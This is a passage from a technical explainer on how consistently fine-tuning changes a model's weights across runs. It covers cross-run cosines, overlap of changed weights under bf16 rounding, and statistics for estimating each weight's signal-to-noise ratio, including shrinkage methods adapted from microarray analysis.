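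For each layer, the length of the update was almost the same in all 50 runs, and so was the angle $\theta$ between any two updates. The cross-run cosine for that layer is $\cos\theta$. The fine-tuned models also lay at almost exactly the same distance from their centre (the average of all 50), with a mean distance of 13.133 and a standard deviation of 0.004. Jang and colleagues describe the models as lying on a "thin shell".

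In high-dimensional noise, the distance from the centre varies little relative to its size, because its square is a sum of squared deviations over very many weights. If the noise is normal, the relative spread of the distance is $1/\sqrt{2m_{\text{eff}}}$, where $m_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of weights. A spread of 0.03% therefore implies about 5 million effective weights, in a network with nearly 90 million. The distance varied more for averages of three runs, by 0.025 around 7.439, which would imply only about 44,000 effective weights. Even with that few, a single pair of runs would measure the cosine to within about 0.005.

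The angles were smaller, and the updates therefore more consistent, for the biases (constants added to a layer's output) and the final classifier than for the attention and feed-forward matrices. The angles also shrank as training went on. Jang and colleagues found similarly stable angles with other architectures, optimisers and data sets, usually from five runs each. The angles they computed for single rows of a matrix varied much more than those for whole layers, because each row has far fewer weights over which the noise can cancel.

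**Checking the distances.** If the run-specific parts are independent, averaging $N$ runs should bring the result closer to the centre in a predictable way. The true centre is unknown, and the 50-run average stands in for it. That average includes the $N$ runs, so the expected distance is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{N} - \frac{1}{50}}$$

rather than $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the sum of the variances of all the weights. The distance of 13.133 for single runs gives $\sigma = 13.27$, and the other distances follow from it.

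| Runs averaged | Measured distance | Predicted distance | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.133 | (used to find $\sigma$) | 79.72 |
| 2 | 9.192 | 9.191 | 80.24 |
| 3 | 7.439 | 7.426 | 80.35 |
| 5 | 5.633 | 5.628 | 80.47 |
| 50 | about 0 | 0 | 80.59 |

The averages match the formula to within 0.2%. (The paper elsewhere labels the 5.63 as an average of four runs, but the formula gives 6.36 for four, so five must be right.) This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula has to hold on average over all the ways of picking $N$ runs out of 50. But each average here uses only one choice of runs, and it can only be this close to the formula if the noise is spread over a great many directions.

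Accuracy rose as the noise averaged out. It rose more on five harder image collections, from 46.37% for single runs to 48.85% for the 50-run average. Jang and colleagues then added random noise to the centre, layer by layer, matching the size of the real deviations. These models were about as accurate as real fine-tunes at the same distance from the centre. For this model, at least, the run-specific part seems to act as noise that slightly hurts performance.

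**The interpolation ratio.** Averaging two runs leaves half of the noise variance. The Model Stock method reduces the error further by moving the average part of the way back towards the pretrained weights. The best fraction to keep is the $t$ that makes $t\,\bar d$ as close as possible to $\mu$, where $\bar d$ is the average update:

$$t = \frac{\bar d \cdot \mu}{\|\bar d\|^2} \approx \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \sigma_j^2} = \frac{2\cos\theta}{1+\cos\theta}$$

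This is the reliability formula at $n = 2$. Jang and colleagues derived it from the geometry of a triangle, and their version for $N$ runs is also $R_N$. With two runs and a cosine of 0.2, only a third of the average update should remain.

The method computes $t$ separately for each layer. Using a single ratio for the whole model lowered accuracy on the harder collections from 48.84% to 46.40%, which is another reason to look at cosines by layer. The full method repeats the merging after every pass through the data, and with two runs it reached 79.89% on ImageNet and 50.99% on the harder collections. A plain average of 48 models with varied settings reached 79.76% and 52.08%.

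The distances before and after this correction give an estimate of the overall cosine. Moving the two-run average back towards the pretrained weights cut its distance from the centre from 9.19 to 7.62. In theory the move multiplies the squared distance by $t$, so $t$ was about 0.69 and the cosine about 0.52. Averages of three and five runs both give about 0.51. Adjusting for the fact that the centre is itself an estimate lowers these cosines slightly, so roughly half of a typical update's squared length was shared across runs.

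That may be near the high end of what to expect. These were long full fine-tunes, with 10 to 16 passes over a large data set. Every run also saw the same images, and a cosine between runs that only reshuffle the data leaves out most of the variation that a new sample would add.

### Whether the strongest directions repeat

For language models, Altaf measured something related but different. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength (the singular vectors and singular values). Altaf took the 16 strongest output directions of each matrix's update in two runs and measured how much the spaces they span overlap. If the columns of $U_A$ and $U_B$ hold those directions, the overlap is

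$$\frac{\|U_A^\top U_B\|_F^2}{16}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 if the two spaces coincide. For random spaces it is 16 divided by the number of rows of the matrix.

| Updates compared | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction data, two seeds | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Wikipedia, two seeds | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Python code, two seeds | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Instruction data and Wikipedia | 0.22 | 0.13 |
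| Instruction data and Python code | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Random spaces | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The two supervised fine-tunes on instruction data overlapped by 0.32 and 0.51, compared with 0.04 and 0.02 expected by chance. Changing the seed also changed the sample of examples, so these numbers include variation that reshuffling alone leaves out. Part of the overlap is not specific to instruction data. On Qwen, the overlap between an instruction run and a Wikipedia run exceeded chance by about 60% as much as the overlap between two instruction runs did. On SmolLM2, it exceeded chance by about a fifth as much.

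The update's stable rank and length repeated much better across runs than its directions. On Qwen, the stable rank of the instruction update was 0.097 with one seed and 0.096 with the other, and the lengths were 10.4 and 10.5. Comparing only these summaries would suggest that the two runs had changed the weights in the same way, although two-thirds of the space spanned by their strongest directions was different.

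These overlaps can't be used in the formulas for the SNR or reliability. They ignore signs, so an update and its exact opposite would have an overlap of 1 and a cosine of −1. They also leave out everything beyond the top 16 directions, which accounts for most of the squared length of these updates. Altaf had only two runs of each kind, on models of about half a billion weights or fewer. The overlap is useful for checking whether the strongest patterns repeat, but the cosine is a better measure of how much of the whole update repeats.

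### Whether the same weights change

Many released models come only in bf16, where a large share of the weights may look unchanged after fine-tuning. Researchers who study these models often compare which weights changed and ignore the size of each change.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared two runs with different seeds, each of which changed 36.7% of all the weights. The second run changed 60.5% of the weights that the first run had changed. A run that picked its weights uniformly at random would be expected to change 36.7% of them, so the observed overlap was 1.6 times the overlap expected by chance.

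They also compared two runs that differed in the seed, the data and the training algorithm. The second run changed 59.1% of the weights that the first had changed, 2.6 times the 23.0% expected by chance. This ratio is larger than when only the seed differed, but the comparison used a different base model and the runs changed fewer weights, which by itself allows a higher ratio. Still, if the overlap came mainly from what the runs had learned, it should weaken when they learn from different data, so it looks more like a property of the starting weights.

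In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in five released models that different teams had trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight base model. All five were trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, but the data and algorithms varied. They measured the Jaccard overlap between two models, which is the number of weights that changed in both divided by the number that changed in at least one. In the 13th block of the network, the average overlap for the seven weight matrices was between 0.55 and 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. For the matrix that produces the attention queries, it was 0.58, compared with 0.43 by chance.

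Jaccard overlap is on a different scale from the measure Mukherjee and colleagues used. If both runs change the same number of weights, a Jaccard overlap of 0.58, against 0.43 expected by chance, corresponds to about 73% against 60% on their measure. The excess over chance is therefore smaller than in the two-seed comparison. The five models were trained with different recipes, so they show that some overlap remains when the recipe changes, but they can't show how much a change of seed alone would remove.

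The changed weights also formed stripes along the rows of some matrices and the columns of others. The stripes were in the same places in most of the five models. Zhu and colleagues already saw stripes after 240 steps of a separate training run. Weights chosen uniformly at random would not form stripes, so something systematic determines which weights change.

### Why so many weights look unchanged

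The two groups disagree about why most weights don't change. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute it mainly to the training data. Reinforcement learning often trains a model on text it wrote itself, or on text very similar to what it has already learned, so there is little to correct. As evidence, they report that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar text left only 7% to 8% unchanged.

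Zhu and colleagues argue that the weights receive updates, but many are too small to appear in bf16. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports supporting measurements from a 30-billion-weight model in five reinforcement learning set-ups. Fewer than 1% of the bf16 weights changed between consecutive synchronisations of the model, but the sparsity arose only when the program converted the 32-bit weights to bf16. Converting to another 16-bit format with finer steps raised the share of changed weights to 2.4%.

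On the evidence so far, rounding explains most of the unchanged weights. This is consistent with the experiments of Mukherjee and colleagues, because familiar training text could well lead to smaller updates, which rounding then hides. Zhu and colleagues add that rounding can't explain everything. The training software accumulates gradients in 32 bits, so something else must also make the larger changes recur in the same places.

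Even the number of changed weights depends on how a change is defined. Mukherjee and colleagues treat two values as equal if they differ by at most 0.00001, while Zhu and colleagues require the stored bf16 values to be identical. With a fixed tolerance, a small weight can double and still count as unchanged. For DeepScaleR, one of the five released models, 54% of the weights are unchanged under the exact-match rule. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, applied the 0.00001 tolerance to the same model and got 77%.

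### A fairer baseline for overlap

The chance levels above hold only if every weight is equally likely to change. Rounding makes that doubtful, because the step between neighbouring bf16 values grows with the size of the weight. Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that at a learning rate of 0.000003, a single training step is likely to show only in weights smaller than about 0.0008. Zhu and colleagues found more small weights among the changed ones than chance would predict. Since every run starts from the same weights, this bias toward small weights alone creates overlap between runs.

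A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that half of the weights are small and change with probability 0.6, while the other half are large and change with probability 0.134. On average 36.7% of the weights change, as in the two-seed comparison. Now suppose that the two runs are completely independent, so that a change in one makes a change in the other no more likely for any given weight. The expected overlap is

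$$\frac{0.6^2 + 0.134^2}{0.6 + 0.134} \approx 0.51$$

About 51% of the weights that changed in one run would also change in the other, rather than 36.7%, so the observed 60.5% would exceed chance by 9 percentage points instead of 24. In general, if each weight has its own probability $p$ of changing, the overlap between independent runs is the average of $p$ plus its variance divided by that average. Probabilities of about 0.66 and 0.07 would account for the entire 60.5%.

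This is an argument, not a published result. Neither Mukherjee and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues report an overlap baseline that allows for weight size, and the real probabilities could be much closer together than in the example. But anyone with the starting weights and two fine-tuned models can check:

1. Within each matrix, sort the weights into bins by their absolute starting size. One bin for each power of two is a natural choice, because the step between bf16 values is constant within it.
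2. For each bin $b$, count the weights, $N_b$, and find the shares that changed in the two runs, $p_b$ and $q_b$.
3. Add up $N_b\, p_b\, q_b$ over all the bins and matrices. This is the number of weights expected to change in both runs if they share nothing beyond weight size and matrix.
4. Divide by the number of weights that changed in the first run, and compare the result with the observed overlap.

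The bins should depend only on what was known before training. Binning the weights by how active their row was during fine-tuning, for example, would make the stripes part of the baseline, and the stripes may be the kind of consistency a researcher wants to detect.

An experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows that the overlap depends on the starting weights, but not which property of those weights matters. They rotated or reordered the internal coordinates of two layers in a way that left the model's output unchanged, then trained the model again. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to the chance level in those two layers and stayed high in the others. They conclude that the structure of the pretrained weights determines where the updates go. But the rotation also changed the size of the weight at each position, so an overlap due purely to weight size would also have vanished.

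### The same weights can move in different directions

Even an overlap well above a fair baseline would not show that the updates have a part in common, because the same weights could move up in one run and down in the other. Wu and colleagues compared the updates of two pairs of reinforcement learning models, one pair with 1.5 billion weights and one with 7 billion. In nearly every layer, each pair's updates were almost orthogonal. One of the smaller models was DeepScaleR, so a model can share many changed positions with its relatives and still have an update nearly orthogonal to that of another model from the same base.

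Wu and colleagues also found that merging two 7-billion-weight reinforcement learning models made them worse at school mathematics with every standard method they tried, while merging two supervised fine-tunes made them better. This fits with the low cosines, because averaging two updates with almost nothing in common halves each one without reinforcing either. But the models in each pair came from different teams with different recipes, and rounding to bf16 adds noise that lowers the cosine further. Updates from two seeds of one recipe, saved in 32 bits, could agree much better.

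With weights saved in 32 bits, nearly every weight changes in every run, so the overlap is close to 100% and uninformative, and the cosine is the measure to use. For models that exist only in bf16, a useful measure is the share of weights changed in both runs that moved in the same direction. If the updates have no shared part, the expected share is 50% regardless of weight size, so no correction for size is needed.

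## Estimating the signal-to-noise ratio of each weight across runs

Estimating the SNR of each weight shows how consistency is distributed across the weights, which the cross-run cosine can't. With five runs, each estimate is very noisy, and a ranking of a billion weights will put those with the largest overestimates near the top.

### Five statistics for one weight

The table applies the usual candidates to weights A and B from the five-run example, with changes in units of 0.0001.

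| Statistic | Formula | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over variance | $\lvert\bar d_j\rvert / s_j^2$ | 32 | 0.15 |
| SNR (mean over standard deviation) | $\lvert\bar d_j\rvert / s_j$ | 8.2 | 0.39 |
| Squared SNR | $\bar d_j^2 / s_j^2$ | 68 | 0.15 |
| t statistic | $\sqrt{n}\,\bar d_j / s_j$ | 18.4 | 0.88 |
| Sign agreement | share of runs in the majority direction | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

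Mean over variance ranks weights poorly because it depends on the unit. In units of 0.001, weight A would score 323 instead of 32. A weight whose changes were all a tenth the size of A's would score ten times higher despite being equally consistent. The ratio is useful, however, for judging whether a new run contains the shared part. If the noise is independent between weights, multiplying each weight's change in the new run by that weight's signed mean over variance and adding up the results gives the clearest answer.

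The other four have no unit. The SNR is the easiest to interpret. The squared SNR has a noise-weighted average of $c/(1-c)$, where $c$ is the cosine. The t statistic is the one to use for significance tests.

Sign agreement ignores the size of the changes, so one outlier run can't dominate it, but it is very coarse when there are few runs. With five runs, the signs all agree by chance for 1 in 16 weights whose changes have no shared part, or 62.5 million out of a billion such weights. A weight with a true SNR of 1 passes the same check only 42% of the time.

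In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a similar statistic on gradients. For each weight of GPT-2 Small, they measured how often the gradient kept its sign when they reworded a prompt, and averaged this over 100 prompts. A cutoff of 0.70 kept 20% of the weights. That cutoff would be far too lenient for five fine-tuning runs, which give only one set of five signs per weight. By chance, 37.5% of the weights would pass because at least four of their five signs agreed.

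### Computing the mean and variance one run at a time

Nobody needs to hold all the runs in memory to compute these statistics. Welford's algorithm keeps two numbers per weight, the running mean $\bar d$ and the running sum of squared deviations $M$, both starting at zero. When run $k$ finishes, with change $d$, the program computes

$$\Delta = d - \bar d, \qquad \bar d \leftarrow \bar d + \frac{\Delta}{k}, \qquad M \leftarrow M + \Delta\,(d - \bar d)$$

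where the last step uses the new mean. After $n$ runs, $s^2 = M/(n-1)$. For weight A, the mean goes through 2.1, 1.95, 2.1, 2.05 and 2.1, and $M$ through 0, 0.045, 0.18, 0.21 and 0.26. The last value is the sum of squares found earlier. A third array can count the runs in which each weight went up, which gives the sign agreement.

The textbook shortcut of adding up $d^2$ and subtracting $n\bar d^2$ at the end is risky because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. It fails badly when applied to the fine-tuned weights instead of their changes. For a weight near 1 with the same spread as A, the squares add up to about 5. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 5 are about 180 times further apart than the difference being computed, so the calculated variance can even be negative. It is better to use Welford's algorithm on the changes.

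Two sets of runs processed on different machines can be merged exactly. The means combine in proportion to the numbers of runs, and

$$M = M_1 + M_2 + (\bar d_1 - \bar d_2)^2\,\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1 + n_2}$$

### How large a ratio noise produces

The mean of a few random changes is never exactly zero, so even a weight with no shared part gets a positive SNR. For normally distributed changes, the average estimate of the squared SNR is

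$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\bar d_j^2}{s_j^2}\right] = \frac{n-1}{n-3}\left(\delta_j^2 + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

There are two errors here. The $1/n$ comes from the noise left in the mean, and the factor $(n-1)/(n-3)$ arises because dividing by a variance that happens to be too small inflates the ratio more than an overestimate deflates it. With $\delta_j = 0$, the formula gives $(n-1)/(n(n-3))$:

| Runs | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
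|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared SNR from noise alone | infinite | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

These noise-only values are large compared with real signals. The cosines of 0.14 to 0.24 that Park and Cho measured between LoRA updates correspond to an overall squared SNR of 0.16 to 0.32, so five runs of pure noise would appear more consistent than the LoRA updates are. Even 15 runs can be too few. For the 15 seeds in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, the cosine of 0.026 implies a squared SNR of 0.027, while noise alone would give 0.078.

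Solving the formula for $\delta_j^2$ gives an estimator that is right on average for four or more runs:

$$\hat\delta_j^2 = \frac{n-3}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\bar d_j^2}{s_j^2} - \frac{1}{n}$$

With five runs, the correction halves the naive value and subtracts 0.2. Weight A's value falls from 67.8 to 33.7, which lowers its estimated SNR from 8.2 to 5.8. Weight B's value falls from 0.15 to −0.12. Anyone who averages over many weights should keep negative estimates, even though a square can't be negative, because replacing them with zero brings the upward bias back. For a single weight, the corrected estimate is still very unreliable, and with five runs its variance is infinite.

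For a group of weights, it is more stable to estimate the signal and the noise separately and divide only at the end:

$$\frac{\sum_j \left(\bar d_j^2 - s_j^2/n\right)}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

Each term in the numerator is the average of $d_{ij}d_{kj}$ over all pairs of different runs, so this estimate works with as few as two runs. The cross-run cosine is made up of the same products.

The distribution of the t statistics over all weights can show whether the consistent change is spread across all the weights or concentrated in some of them, which the cosine alone cannot. Suppose the cosine is 0.2 and there are five runs. If every weight has an SNR of 0.5, about 0.2% of the weights will have a t statistic beyond ±10. If a fifth of the weights change almost identically in every run and the rest are noise, just over 20% will be beyond ±10.

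### Why a ranking first picks weights with small variances

A sample standard deviation from five runs is imprecise. If each weight's changes are normally distributed across runs, the estimate is less than a tenth of the true value for about 0.02% of weights, or 197,000 in a billion. Dividing a mean change of typical size by such a small estimate gives a very large t statistic.

Among a billion weights with no shared part, about 50,000 would exceed weight A's t of 18.4, and the largest t would typically be about 280. A's t is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if A were the only weight tested. A null weight with a t close to A's usually has a mean about 2.1 true standard errors from zero, which is unremarkable. Its t is so large because its standard deviation was underestimated by a factor of about nine.

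Geneticists had the same problem in the early 2000s with microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, usually with only a few repeats. Smyth (2004), in *Linear Models and Empirical Bayes Methods for Assessing Differential Expression*, analysed four microarrays comparing normal zebrafish with zebrafish that carry a mutation in the gene BMP2. BMP2 should have ranked first, but several other genes had t statistics larger in absolute value than its −23.9. One had a t statistic of 39.1, although its activity had changed only about half as much as BMP2's on a logarithmic scale.

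### Adding a constant or shrinking the variance

Tusher, Tibshirani and Chu (2001), in *Significance analysis of microarrays applied to the ionizing radiation response*, added a positive constant $a$ to the denominator. For weights, their score becomes

$$\frac{\bar d_j}{s_j/\sqrt{n} + a}$$

The constant hardly affects noisy weights, but it prevents a tiny standard error from producing a huge score. They chose $a$ to make the spread of the scores as similar as possible for genes with small and large standard errors. They then applied the method to 6,800 genes in human cells exposed to radiation. The estimated share of false positives among the selected genes was 35%, 24% and 18% at three thresholds, compared with 45%, 35% and 28% without the constant. Ranking genes by the size of the change alone gave 73% to 84%.

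Smyth's method adjusts the variance itself. It treats the variances of all the genes (here, weights) in a pool as scattered around a typical value $s_0^2$, and moves each estimate towards it:

$$\tilde s_j^2 = \frac{\nu_0 s_0^2 + (n-1)s_j^2}{\nu_0 + n - 1}, \qquad \tilde t_j = \frac{\bar d_j}{\tilde s_j/\sqrt{n}}$$

The pool counts as much as $\nu_0$ extra degrees of freedom would. When $\nu_0 = 0$, $\tilde t_j$ is the ordinary t statistic. When $\nu_0$ is infinite, all weights share one variance, so the ranking depends only on the size of the mean. If the model is right, $\tilde t_j$ for a weight with no shared part follows a t distribution with $\nu_0 + n - 1$ degrees of freedom.

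Both constants come from the data. The logarithms of the sample variances scatter partly because five runs are few and partly because the true variances differ, and the two contributions add up:

$$\operatorname{var}(\log s_j^2) = \psi'\!\left(\frac{n-1}{2}\right) + \psi'\!\left(\frac{\nu_0}{2}\right)$$

Here $\psi'$ is the trigamma function, which standard numerical libraries provide. With five runs, the first term is 0.645. If the observed variance is 1.29, the second term is also 0.645 and $\nu_0$ is 4, which makes $s_0^2$ the geometric mean of the sample variances. If the observed variance is 0.645 or less, there is no evidence that the true variances differ, and $\nu_0$ is infinite.

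For example, consider a third weight, C, alongside the earlier pair, with changes of 0.31, 0.29, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.28 for C. If all three weights belong to a pool with $s_0^2 = 1$ and $\nu_0 = 4$, then with five runs each weight's shrunken variance is halfway between its own variance and 1.

| | Mean | Variance | Ordinary t | Shrunken variance | Moderated t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight A | 2.1 | 0.065 | 18.4 | 0.533 | 6.4 |
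| Weight B | 1.0 | 6.5 | 0.88 | 3.75 | 1.15 |
| Weight C | 0.3 | 0.00025 | 42.4 | 0.500 | 0.95 |

The ordinary t-statistic ranks C far above A. After shrinkage, A ranks first and C last, because a mean of 0.3 is small when weights typically vary by about 1 between runs.

On the zebrafish data, Smyth's method ranked the array's two copies of BMP2 first and second, followed by the two copies of a gene that BMP2 is known to act on. Smyth also simulated experiments with 15,000 genes, of which 300 had really changed, and four degrees of freedom, the same as five runs would give. When $\nu_0$ was 4, a changed gene outranked an unchanged one 75.9% of the time with the moderated t and 74.8% with the ordinary t. The gain over the whole ranking is small, but errors at the top matter more to someone who will follow up only a short list. When the true variances were almost equal, ranking by the mean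 alone did as well as the moderated t. The simulated data followed the method's assumptions, so the method could do worse on real data.

### Which weights to pool

Weight C's moderated t of 0.95 depends heavily on the pool. Suppose C is in a row of weights that all barely move, with a typical standard deviation of 0.02. Then $s_0^2$ is 0.0004, and with the same $\nu_0$ the moderated t is 37, which would make C one of the most consistent weights in the model.

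Pooling quiet and noisy weights therefore hides real changes in the quiet ones and makes the noisy ones look too consistent. With five runs and $\nu_0 = 4$, shrinkage can at most halve a noisy weight's estimated variance, which raises its t statistic by up to 41%.

Pooling the weights of one matrix is a reasonable default because they share a learning rate and a role in the network. Adam also rescales each step, which probably makes their noise more alike. Pooling across different kinds of layers is harder to justify, because Jang and colleagues found much more consistent updates in biases and the final classifier than in attention and feed-forward matrices.

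Pooling by row or column may be better still if the noise follows the same pattern as the weight changes. In the reinforcement learning models that Zhu and colleagues compared, the stripes of changed weights ran along the rows of the query, key and value matrices and along the columns of the attention output matrix. The stripes show only which stored weights changed, so it is a guess that the noise follows them, to be checked against the variances. A row of a few thousand weights is still large enough to estimate $\nu_0$ and $s_0^2$ fairly well.

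Pooling by starting size makes the most sense for weights saved in bf16, where rounding noise grows with the size of the weight. In 32-bit runs, there is less reason to expect the noise to depend on a weight's size.

A histogram of $\log s_j^2$ shows whether a pool is reasonable. If it has two humps, the pool should be split. A few extremely noisy weights cause a different problem by lowering the estimate of $\nu_0$ for all the others. R-universe's *Package 'limma'*, the manual for software that implements Smyth's method, refers to a 2016 extension by Phipson and colleagues that protects against such outliers.

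### When the mean and variance mislead

A mean and a variance completely describe normally distributed changes, but otherwise very different distributions can have the same mean and variance. Five runs provide too little data to show the distribution of changes for any single weight, so the researcher can look at many weights together. A random sample of a million weights per matrix is enough, and the researcher has to keep the individual changes only for those.

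Training may end in one of two solutions, so that a weight changes by about +2 in three runs and −2 in the other two. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation 2.2, so the change looks like noise even though the weight matters in both solutions. If $n$ runs don't form clusters, the cosine between any two updates should be about $-1/(n-1)$ after subtracting the mean update, or −0.25 with five runs. Clearly positive cosines within two groups of runs are a sign of clusters. Jang and colleagues found almost the same angle between any two of their 50 fine-tunes, so those runs showed no such grouping.

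The changes may be heavy-tailed, with some weights hardly moving in most runs and jumping in one. Flagging values more than three standard deviations from the mean can't catch this with fewer than 11 runs, because with $n$ runs no value can be more than $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ sample standard deviations away. For five runs that limit is 1.79. A better check is to standardise each deviation, $r_{ij} = (d_{ij} - \bar d_j)/s_j$, and average $r_{ij}^4$ over runs and sampled weights. With five runs, normal changes give 1.28. Weights with one outlier and four equal changes would give 2.08, and weights in two tight clusters of three and two would give 0.75. A mixture of both could average out to a normal-looking value, so plotting the per-weight averages also helps.

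One diverged run affects the t statistics of nearly every weight. If weight A had changed by 20 in the fifth run instead of 2.3, its t statistic would fall from 18.4 to 1.6, although all five changes would still be positive. When one run's changes are far larger than the others, every t statistic approaches 1 or −1, and the histogram has sharp peaks at those values. Comparing the lengths of the updates and counting how often each run deviates most from the mean can identify the run responsible. If five runs are comparable, each should deviate most for about 20% of the weights.

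The rule for excluding failed runs, such as a limit on the final loss, should be set in advance. Excluding a run because its weights differ from those of the other runs would raise the estimated SNR even if the weight changes were only noise.

If rounding keeps a weight unchanged in every run, its SNR is zero divided by zero, so it is best to count such weights and leave them out of the SNR estimates. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, examined 40 published fine-tunes of SmolVLA, a robot-control model, that store most of their trained weights in bf16. In a typical fine-tune, 22% of the sampled weights were identical to the base model's, and about 12% were so large that no single step at the learning rate used could change them.

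Weights that move by a single rounding step are harder to spot. If a weight moves by the same step in $k$ of five runs and doesn't change in the others, its t statistic is 1, 1.63, 2.45 or 4 for $k$ from 1 to 4, and infinite for $k = 5$, whatever the size of the step. Spikes at these values in the histogram of t are a sign of rounding. A direct check is to divide each change in a weight $w$ by the distance between neighbouring bf16 values, which *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) gives as $2^{\lfloor \log_2 |w| \rfloor - 7}$. If most results are 0, 1 or −1, the standard deviation mainly measures rounding.

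Most of these problems can be seen in one plot of each weight's standard deviation against the size of its mean change, with both axes logarithmic and colour showing how many weights fall at each point. *Probabilistic fine-tuning of pruning masks and PAC-Bayes self-bounded learning* (2021) has a similar plot of the final weights over 30 runs with different data orders, and Tusher and colleagues plotted each gene's score against its scatter. Weights with the same SNR lie on a diagonal line. A diverged run or single rounding steps concentrate the weights along the line for an SNR of 0.45 (a t of 1). A tail towards very small standard deviations contains the weights that would wrongly rank first by an ordinary t.

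### Why selected weights look too consistent

Even a good statistic overstates the SNR of the weights selected with it, because a weight is selected partly for being consistent across runs and partly because noise happened to raise its estimate. The corrected estimator doesn't solve this, because it is right on average over all weights but not over the selected ones.

Selecting the weights with the highest estimated SNR can greatly overstate their consistency. Suppose that every weight has a true SNR of 0.5, and a researcher keeps the 1% with the highest estimates from five runs. The average estimate for those weights would be about 4.0, eight times too high, although they are no more consistent than the weights left out. Shrinking the variance estimates reduces the error but can't remove it. Even if the researcher knew every variance exactly, the average estimate would still be 1.7.

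Runs that played no part in the selection don't share its luck. With two held-out runs, $a$ and $b$, the squared SNR of the selected set $S$ is approximately

$$\frac{\sum_{j \in S} d_{aj}\, d_{bj}}{\sum_{j \in S} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_{aj} - d_{bj}\right)^2}$$

In the example, this ratio would be about 0.25, the square of the true SNR. Weights with large changes dominate both sums, so it helps to compute the ratio separately for each matrix.

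A simpler check needs only one held-out run. It measures the percentage of selected weights that move in the direction the other runs predicted. Pure noise gives 50%. The weights in the example would score about 69%, whereas weights with a true SNR of 4 would almost always move in the predicted direction. Reporting this percentage next to a list of consistent weights shows readers how much of the apparent consistency holds in a new run.

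With only five runs, holding one out removes a fifth of the data available for selecting weights. An alternative is to hold out each run in turn, selecting weights with the other four and checking them on the held-out run. The average of the five percentages usually makes the list selected from all five runs look slightly worse than it is, because each list checked was selected from only four. Every selection step, including estimating $\nu_0$ and $s_0^2$, has to be repeated each time without the held-out run, or that run will influence the list it is used to check.

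## Estimating signal-to-noise from the gradients of a single run

Five runs take five times as much compute as one and give only five measurements of each weight's change. A single run computes a gradient for every training example, and some weights receive much more consistent gradients than others. If the weights with more consistent gradients are also the ones whose changes repeat from run to run, one run could replace many.

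Researchers have computed several signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) within a single run, mostly for other purposes. In an idealised case, one of them exactly predicts the SNR across runs. It is much less clear how well any of them predicts it in real fine-tuning.

### The gradient signal-to-noise ratio

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters*, wanted to know why networks with far more weights than training examples still do well on new examples. For weight $j$, let $\tilde g_j$ be the mean of its gradient over all possible training examples, with the network's weights held fixed, and let $\rho_j$ be the standard deviation. The gradient signal-to-noise ratio (GSNR) is

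$$r_j = \frac{\tilde g_j^2}{\rho_j^2}$$

The GSNR is a squared ratio, so its counterpart over runs is the squared SNR, $\delta_j^2$. A GSNR of 0.0001 means that the mean gradient is a hundredth of the standard deviation. If the gradients are normally distributed, 50.4% of the examples then push the weight in the direction of the mean.

Liu and colleagues connected the GSNR to what they call the one-step generalisation ratio. This is the expected fall in the loss on new examples after one step of gradient descent, divided by the expected fall on the training examples. Suppose the step uses the average gradient over $N$ examples. For each weight, that average is $\tilde g_j$ plus an error with variance $\rho_j^2/N$. With a small learning rate $\eta$, the training loss falls by $\eta$ times the squared length of the average gradient, and the error adds to that length:

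$$\mathbb{E}[\text{fall in training loss}] \approx \eta \sum_j \left(\tilde g_j^2 + \frac{\rho_j^2}{N}\right)$$

The loss on new examples falls by $\eta$ times the dot product of the training gradient and the new examples' gradient. Their errors are independent, so the products of errors average to zero and only $\eta \sum_j \tilde g_j^2$ is left. The one-step generalisation ratio is therefore

$$R = \frac{\sum_j \tilde g_j^2}{\sum_j \left(\tilde g_j^2 + \rho_j^2/N\right)} = \sum_j W_j\, \frac{N r_j}{1 + N r_j}$$

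where $W_j$ is the share of the expected fall in training loss that comes from weight $j$. If every weight has the same GSNR $r$, the ratio is simply $Nr/(1+Nr)$.

The expression for $R$ has the same form as the expected cross-run cosine, with $\tilde g_j$ in place of the shared part and $\rho_j^2/N$ in place of the run-to-run variance. So $R$ is also approximately the expected cosine between the summed gradients from two independent data sets of $N$ examples. With plain gradient descent and a very small, constant learning rate, a run's weight update is proportional to such a sum, so the squared SNR of weight $j$ over runs is $N r_j$.

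With $r = 0.0001$ and $N = 10{,}000$, $Nr$ is 1 and the ratio is a half. The loss on new examples falls half as much as the training loss, and the updates from two data sets have a cosine of 0.5. The result depends strongly on the amount of data:

| Training examples | Generalisation ratio and cosine | SNR of each weight | Runs in which a weight moves in its shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 62% |
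| 10,000 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 84% |
| 100,000 | 0.91 | 3.2 | 99.9% |

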